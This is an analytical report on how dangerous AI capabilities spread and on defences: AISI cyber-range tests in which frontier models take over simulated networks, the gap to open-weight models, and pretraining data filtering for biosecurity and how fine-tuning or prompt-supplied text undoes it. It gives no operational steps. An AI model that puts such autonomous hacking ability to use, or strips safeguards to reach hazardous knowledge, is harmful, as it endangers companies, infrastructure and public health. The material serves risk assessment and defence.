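The main objection to controlling the outputs of closed models is that followers can train on the outputs of open-weight models instead. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, and anyone who has downloaded one can generate training data on their own machines. Output controls can therefore protect the newest abilities of closed models for a while, but not abilities that an open-weight model already has.

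## Misuse: how fast dangerous abilities spread and whether withholding data slows them

A dangerous ability that only one large developer has today will probably reach many other groups, either because training gets cheaper or because somebody publishes a model that has it. Heim and Pilz call this delay the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. For abilities that come with general training, such as breaking into computers, the delay now lasts months. Some abilities in biology may spread more slowly because they depend on data that few people hold, and several groups of researchers are trying to keep that data restricted.

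### What defenders can do with the time

Heim and Pilz want large developers to warn governments as soon as they find a dangerous ability, so that officials can work out what would happen if it spread. These developers can also use their strongest models to build defences against the weaker models that other groups will have later. For abilities that are inherently hard to defend against, Heim and Pilz want governments to watch for them early and be ready to delay their spread, if necessary by restricting access to computing power.

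Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's brief on small data, made a similar proposal in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep models that terrorists could misuse from spreading at all, by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters against theft and building safeguards into the models. Toner thinks such measures can work for a while but not indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing any fixed ability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

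Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to prepare for a dangerous ability. It begins when experts can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it, and ends when the ability is widely available. For computer security, she suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, putting the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

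Defenders' time to prepare depends as much on forecasting as on secrecy. Suppose an open-weight model gains an ability five months after the leader's model. Defenders have eight months if evaluators predict the ability three months before the leader's release, but three if evaluators notice it two months after. Toner supports company trials that measure how much a model helps people with hazardous work, partly because they give this kind of warning. She also supports keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear.

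She therefore disagrees with supporters of nonproliferation less than it seems. She writes that many of them, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two, which she wants too. They disagree with her about whether a permanent ban is possible and how intrusive it would become.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for adaptation because controlling which systems people build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses. The access effect increases the number of developers, so any technique that saves data without requiring much more compute makes adaptation more important.

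Adaptation can still fail. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats could also arrive at once, or the owners of power grids and hospitals could take longer to change their systems than the buffer allows. Her argument covers people who misuse AI, and she is less confident that adaptation would help against systems that escape their developers' control.

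### Whether defence gains as much as attack

More capable attackers do not necessarily cause more harm. Tucker and colleagues argue that the net effect of better data efficiency on misuse depends on how easy the field is to defend, how quickly people adopt defences, and whether attackers or defenders improve faster as efficiency rises. They give the example of software that finds security flaws automatically, which attackers can use to look for a way in and developers can use to repair a program before release.

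A small calculation shows why adoption matters so much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good tools, each of which finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Defenders search first, and users receive repairs for a share q of the flaws that defenders find. The number of flaws that attackers find and can still use is

100 × p × (1 − p × q).

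| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | All found flaws repaired | Half repaired | A tenth repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 81.9 |

If defenders repair everything they find (q = 1), better tools help attackers until p reaches 50 per cent and help defenders after that. More generally, the number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2q). When q is a half or less, the number keeps rising until p = 1, so every improvement in the tools helps attackers.

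Defenders also gain less from a head start in tools if they leave flaws unrepaired. Suppose there are 100 flaws, attackers' tools find 50 per cent of them, and defenders' tools find flaws independently of attackers' tools. If defenders repair everything they find, raising their detection rate from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the number of flaws attackers can use from 25 to 5. If they repair only half of what they find, the number falls only from 37.5 to 27.5.

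The model is crude, since similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first, and an attacker may need only one serious flaw. But it identifies repair as the likely bottleneck. An AI model can search code continuously, while a repair needs somebody to confirm the flaw, change the program without breaking it and persuade every user to install the new version. A hospital, for example, may not be able to restart its systems whenever an update arrives. Making flaws easier to find therefore helps defenders much less than it could unless repairs get faster too.

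### Computer security in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over step by step. The leading models improved quickly on these tests during 2026.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | took over the small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | a newer version of Mythos Preview | succeeded on the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and on a second one in 3 of 10 |
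| May | GPT-5.5 | took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | took over a hardened network in every completed run |

The first network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it averaged 22 over its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of a separate set of expert-level security tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

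The network was an easy target in some ways. It had no defenders and lacked common security software, the model started with access to it, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

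GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview in cyber attack tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw these abilities as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If that is right, other developers, including those of open-weight models, will reach the same level without setting out to build a hacking tool.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models found attack paths without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about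 $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

This was still a simulation with no security team watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public using either model would not get the same results. But part of the objection to April's test does not apply to Zero Energy, because the network was hardened and the researchers had not hidden a route for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

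Almost anyone could afford a run at $50. Most attackers lack this ability because the companies that own the models control access to them and can block hacking requests. An open-weight model has no such protection, since its users can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot take it back.

In July, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by four to seven months on cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, matched models from February on individual security tasks, but only a model from the previous November on simulated networks. Long attacks seem to be harder to copy than separate skills, although AISI tested the models on fewer networks than tasks. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with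 DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models on cyber abilities, according to a summary on AISI's blog.

Followers now trail the leading models by fewer months, but the gap in ability has stayed about the same or grown because the leading models are improving faster. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of security tasks leading models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend. At the eight-month rate, a delay of six to ten months means that the leader can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as its followers can. At the 4.7-month rate, a delay of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

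How much defenders can do depends on how many months they have to prepare. A delay of four to seven months from April means an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview's original results between August and November 2026, although AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a large jump. GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch AI's index by September, so the same delay would put its abilities in an open-weight model between January and April 2027. A company that first learned of the threat from AISI's report on 1 December would then have had roughly one to five months to prepare. That is enough time to install overdue security updates and restrict employees' access to sensitive systems, but probably too little to replace the old software in a power station.

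Withholding data would do little to slow the spread of dangerous hacking abilities. Computer code and security manuals are public, defenders need them as much as attackers do, and a model can practise many security tasks on a test machine that checks the results. Safeguards based on scarce data could only work in fields where models can't generate their own training data so easily.

### Why biology is different

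Self-play cannot replace laboratory experiments, so data is a large part of the cost of biological AI. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The public archive of protein structures it learned from took decades to build and cost about $12 billion, which is about 12,000 times the cost of the original training run and up to 240,000 times the cost of one on 2026 hardware.

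Righetti and colleagues think that data may also be a strong bottleneck for harmful biological abilities, though they are uncertain and expect this to vary by problem. Where data is the bottleneck, cheaper chips and better programmers will not help an attacker much. A developer could then make a model safer by leaving certain material out of its training data, and a government could restrict who obtains it.

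### *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of leaving material out of a language model's training data. They wanted an open-weight model that knows little about biological threats and is hard to teach about them, but is otherwise normal. For safety, they measured "proxy" knowledge, harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would also tend to know.

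Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a list of specialised biological terms, and about 92 per cent of documents contained too few to need further checks. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, about one in twelve.

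Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, possibly because a model can use clues in the options. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall noticeably.

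O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after pretraining to disrupt a model's processing of harmful material.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related questions | large drop in scores | large drop in scores |
| Further training on unrelated text | knowledge stayed missing | protection soon failed |
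| Further training on 300 million tokens of related text | mostly resisted | failed much earlier |
| Relevant information supplied in the prompt | model used it | mostly resisted |

Earlier safeguards of the second kind usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, while the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the parameters, whereas a filtered model never acquired it.

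Filtered models still answered well when the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt. This matters because many AI systems can find such passages by searching the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find a document with a search engine could also read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. That reply is convincing for a single fact, but less so for work that combines hundreds of papers, which models do much faster than people. Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped, though no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

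The same weakness can be useful for a closed model. The company could leave hazardous knowledge out of the parameters and keep it in a separate database that the model consults only for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers.

The models in the experiment were small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of that size. Their questions test factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need in a laboratory. The experiment also could not rule out that a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in.

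### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers of specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, also filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. Such models are usually small and openly available, so anyone can modify them. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for them and notes that some developers have cited filtering to justify publishing their models.

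*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested data filtering on ESM-2, a family of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at several kinds of prediction about viruses but hardly affected their predictions about other proteins. The effect was strongest for viruses that infect humans, and it grew with model size. However, further training can restore abilities that filtering has removed, so filtering only delays access to them. A developer who uses filtering to justify publishing a powerful biological model is relying on it too heavily.

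Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds safeguards of some kind in 95 per cent of leading language models but in only 1.4 per cent of other biological AI models. Developers share the training data for about 46 per cent of the models in Epoch's database.

### Controlling the data itself

If people who have the missing data can undo a filter, the data needs protection too. Righetti and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues for Biosecurity Data Levels, a tiered system similar to laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. To obtain a new dataset in a restricted tier, a researcher would have to prove their identity and get approval for the intended use.

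The proposal focuses on new datasets because nobody can withdraw the sequences already in public archives. New data could also matter more. Drug companies and research funders are paying for large collections that do not exist yet, and they can still decide who will have access.

Restricting data would burden honest researchers, who would wait for approval and might be unable to check one another's results. Restricting only a narrow top tier would limit that burden, but it would also miss data whose danger nobody had foreseen. Because little biological data has any protection now, a narrow tier seems a sensible place to start.

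Some developers publish a paper about a tool and withhold the finished tool instead of its data. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such a tool from public information. As agents get better at this, withholding a tool will offer less protection, and access to the original data will matter more.

### How better data efficiency weakens these safeguards

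All these measures depend on a model needing a lot of hazardous data to learn a hazardous ability, so they become weaker as data efficiency rises.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could withstand training on up to 300 million tokens of text with the methods of 2025. If a new method taught a model ten times as much per token, the same experiment would offer assurance only up to 30 million tokens, even though the filtered model had not changed.

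A filter would also have to be more thorough if models needed less data. Suppose a collection of text contains 100,000 hazardous documents and a filter catches 99 per cent of them, leaving 1,000. If a model needs 10,000 documents to learn the dangerous ability, 1,000 are too few. After a tenfold gain in data efficiency, the model would need only 1,000, so the documents the filter missed would be enough.

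Restricted datasets become harder to guard for a similar reason. If an ability requires a million records, a thief has to take most of the collection, and building a new one might cost more than any small group could pay. A minor leak would be enough if the ability required only a thousand records, and a laboratory might produce that many itself. For example, if a method needed only a hundredth of the structures in the protein archive, and the cost fell in proportion, equivalent data would have cost $120 million, which many companies could pay, instead of $12 billion.

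Whether secrecy can still work depends on the kind of gain in data efficiency. If the gain multiplies the data an actor has, written f(a × d) in Tucker and colleagues' model, an actor with no relevant data still has none. Complete secrecy would then still work, and only partial secrecy would lose its value. If the gain adds to the data, written f(d + c), an actor with no data gets the equivalent of c units from elsewhere, such as a published model trained on related biology. In practice both kinds of gain occur together, so even complete secrecy may not be enough.

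Defenders also benefit when models need less data. Tucker and colleagues expect data efficiency to help most where each example is expensive, as in medical and chemical tests. A model that learns from a few dozen samples could help doctors recognise a new disease early in an outbreak, when no more samples exist. But doctors would still need a treatment, and Heim and Pilz note that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even if the defender has the better model.

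### Laboratory skill and materials

Turning a model's dangerous design into an organism still requires someone to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, much of which depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. If these are the main obstacles, easier access to biological data increases the danger less than the preceding argument implies.

Tests of AI models provide little evidence about this, because most of them measure answers on a screen. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines how far such scores are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). For example, a model can answer every question that O'Brien and colleagues used correctly without being able to guide anybody through an experiment.

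But the skill barrier is falling. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that using biological AI tools successfully has required deep expertise, but that AI agents able to operate them may reduce this need. AISI has also run trials in real laboratories. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one hazardous procedure with AI as with the internet alone. In other AISI studies, novices with a language model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and models were more helpful than experts with doctorates when experiments went wrong.

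Completing a whole project is much harder than completing one task. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.1 per cent. If AI help raises the chance for each step to 80 per cent, the chance of finishing rises about a hundredfold, to 11 per cent. But if one step stays at 5 per cent because the novice cannot get the necessary material, the chance of finishing is only 0.7 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows how AI can help a great deal at most stages while a single physical obstacle still prevents most of the harm.

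This is the best argument for controls on materials and services. Righetti and colleagues recommend mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and oversight of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. A company that screens its orders does not need to know which model a customer used, how much data the model was trained on or whether somebody removed its safeguards. Screening therefore remains useful as data efficiency rises, provided suppliers cannot opt out and the screening keeps up with what AI can design.

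Physical defences against disease have the same advantage. Protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks help against natural diseases as well as deliberate attacks, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes. But these defences take years to put in place. If a biological ability spread as quickly as cyber abilities now do, a government that waited for a leading model to demonstrate it would have only a few months to build the defences.
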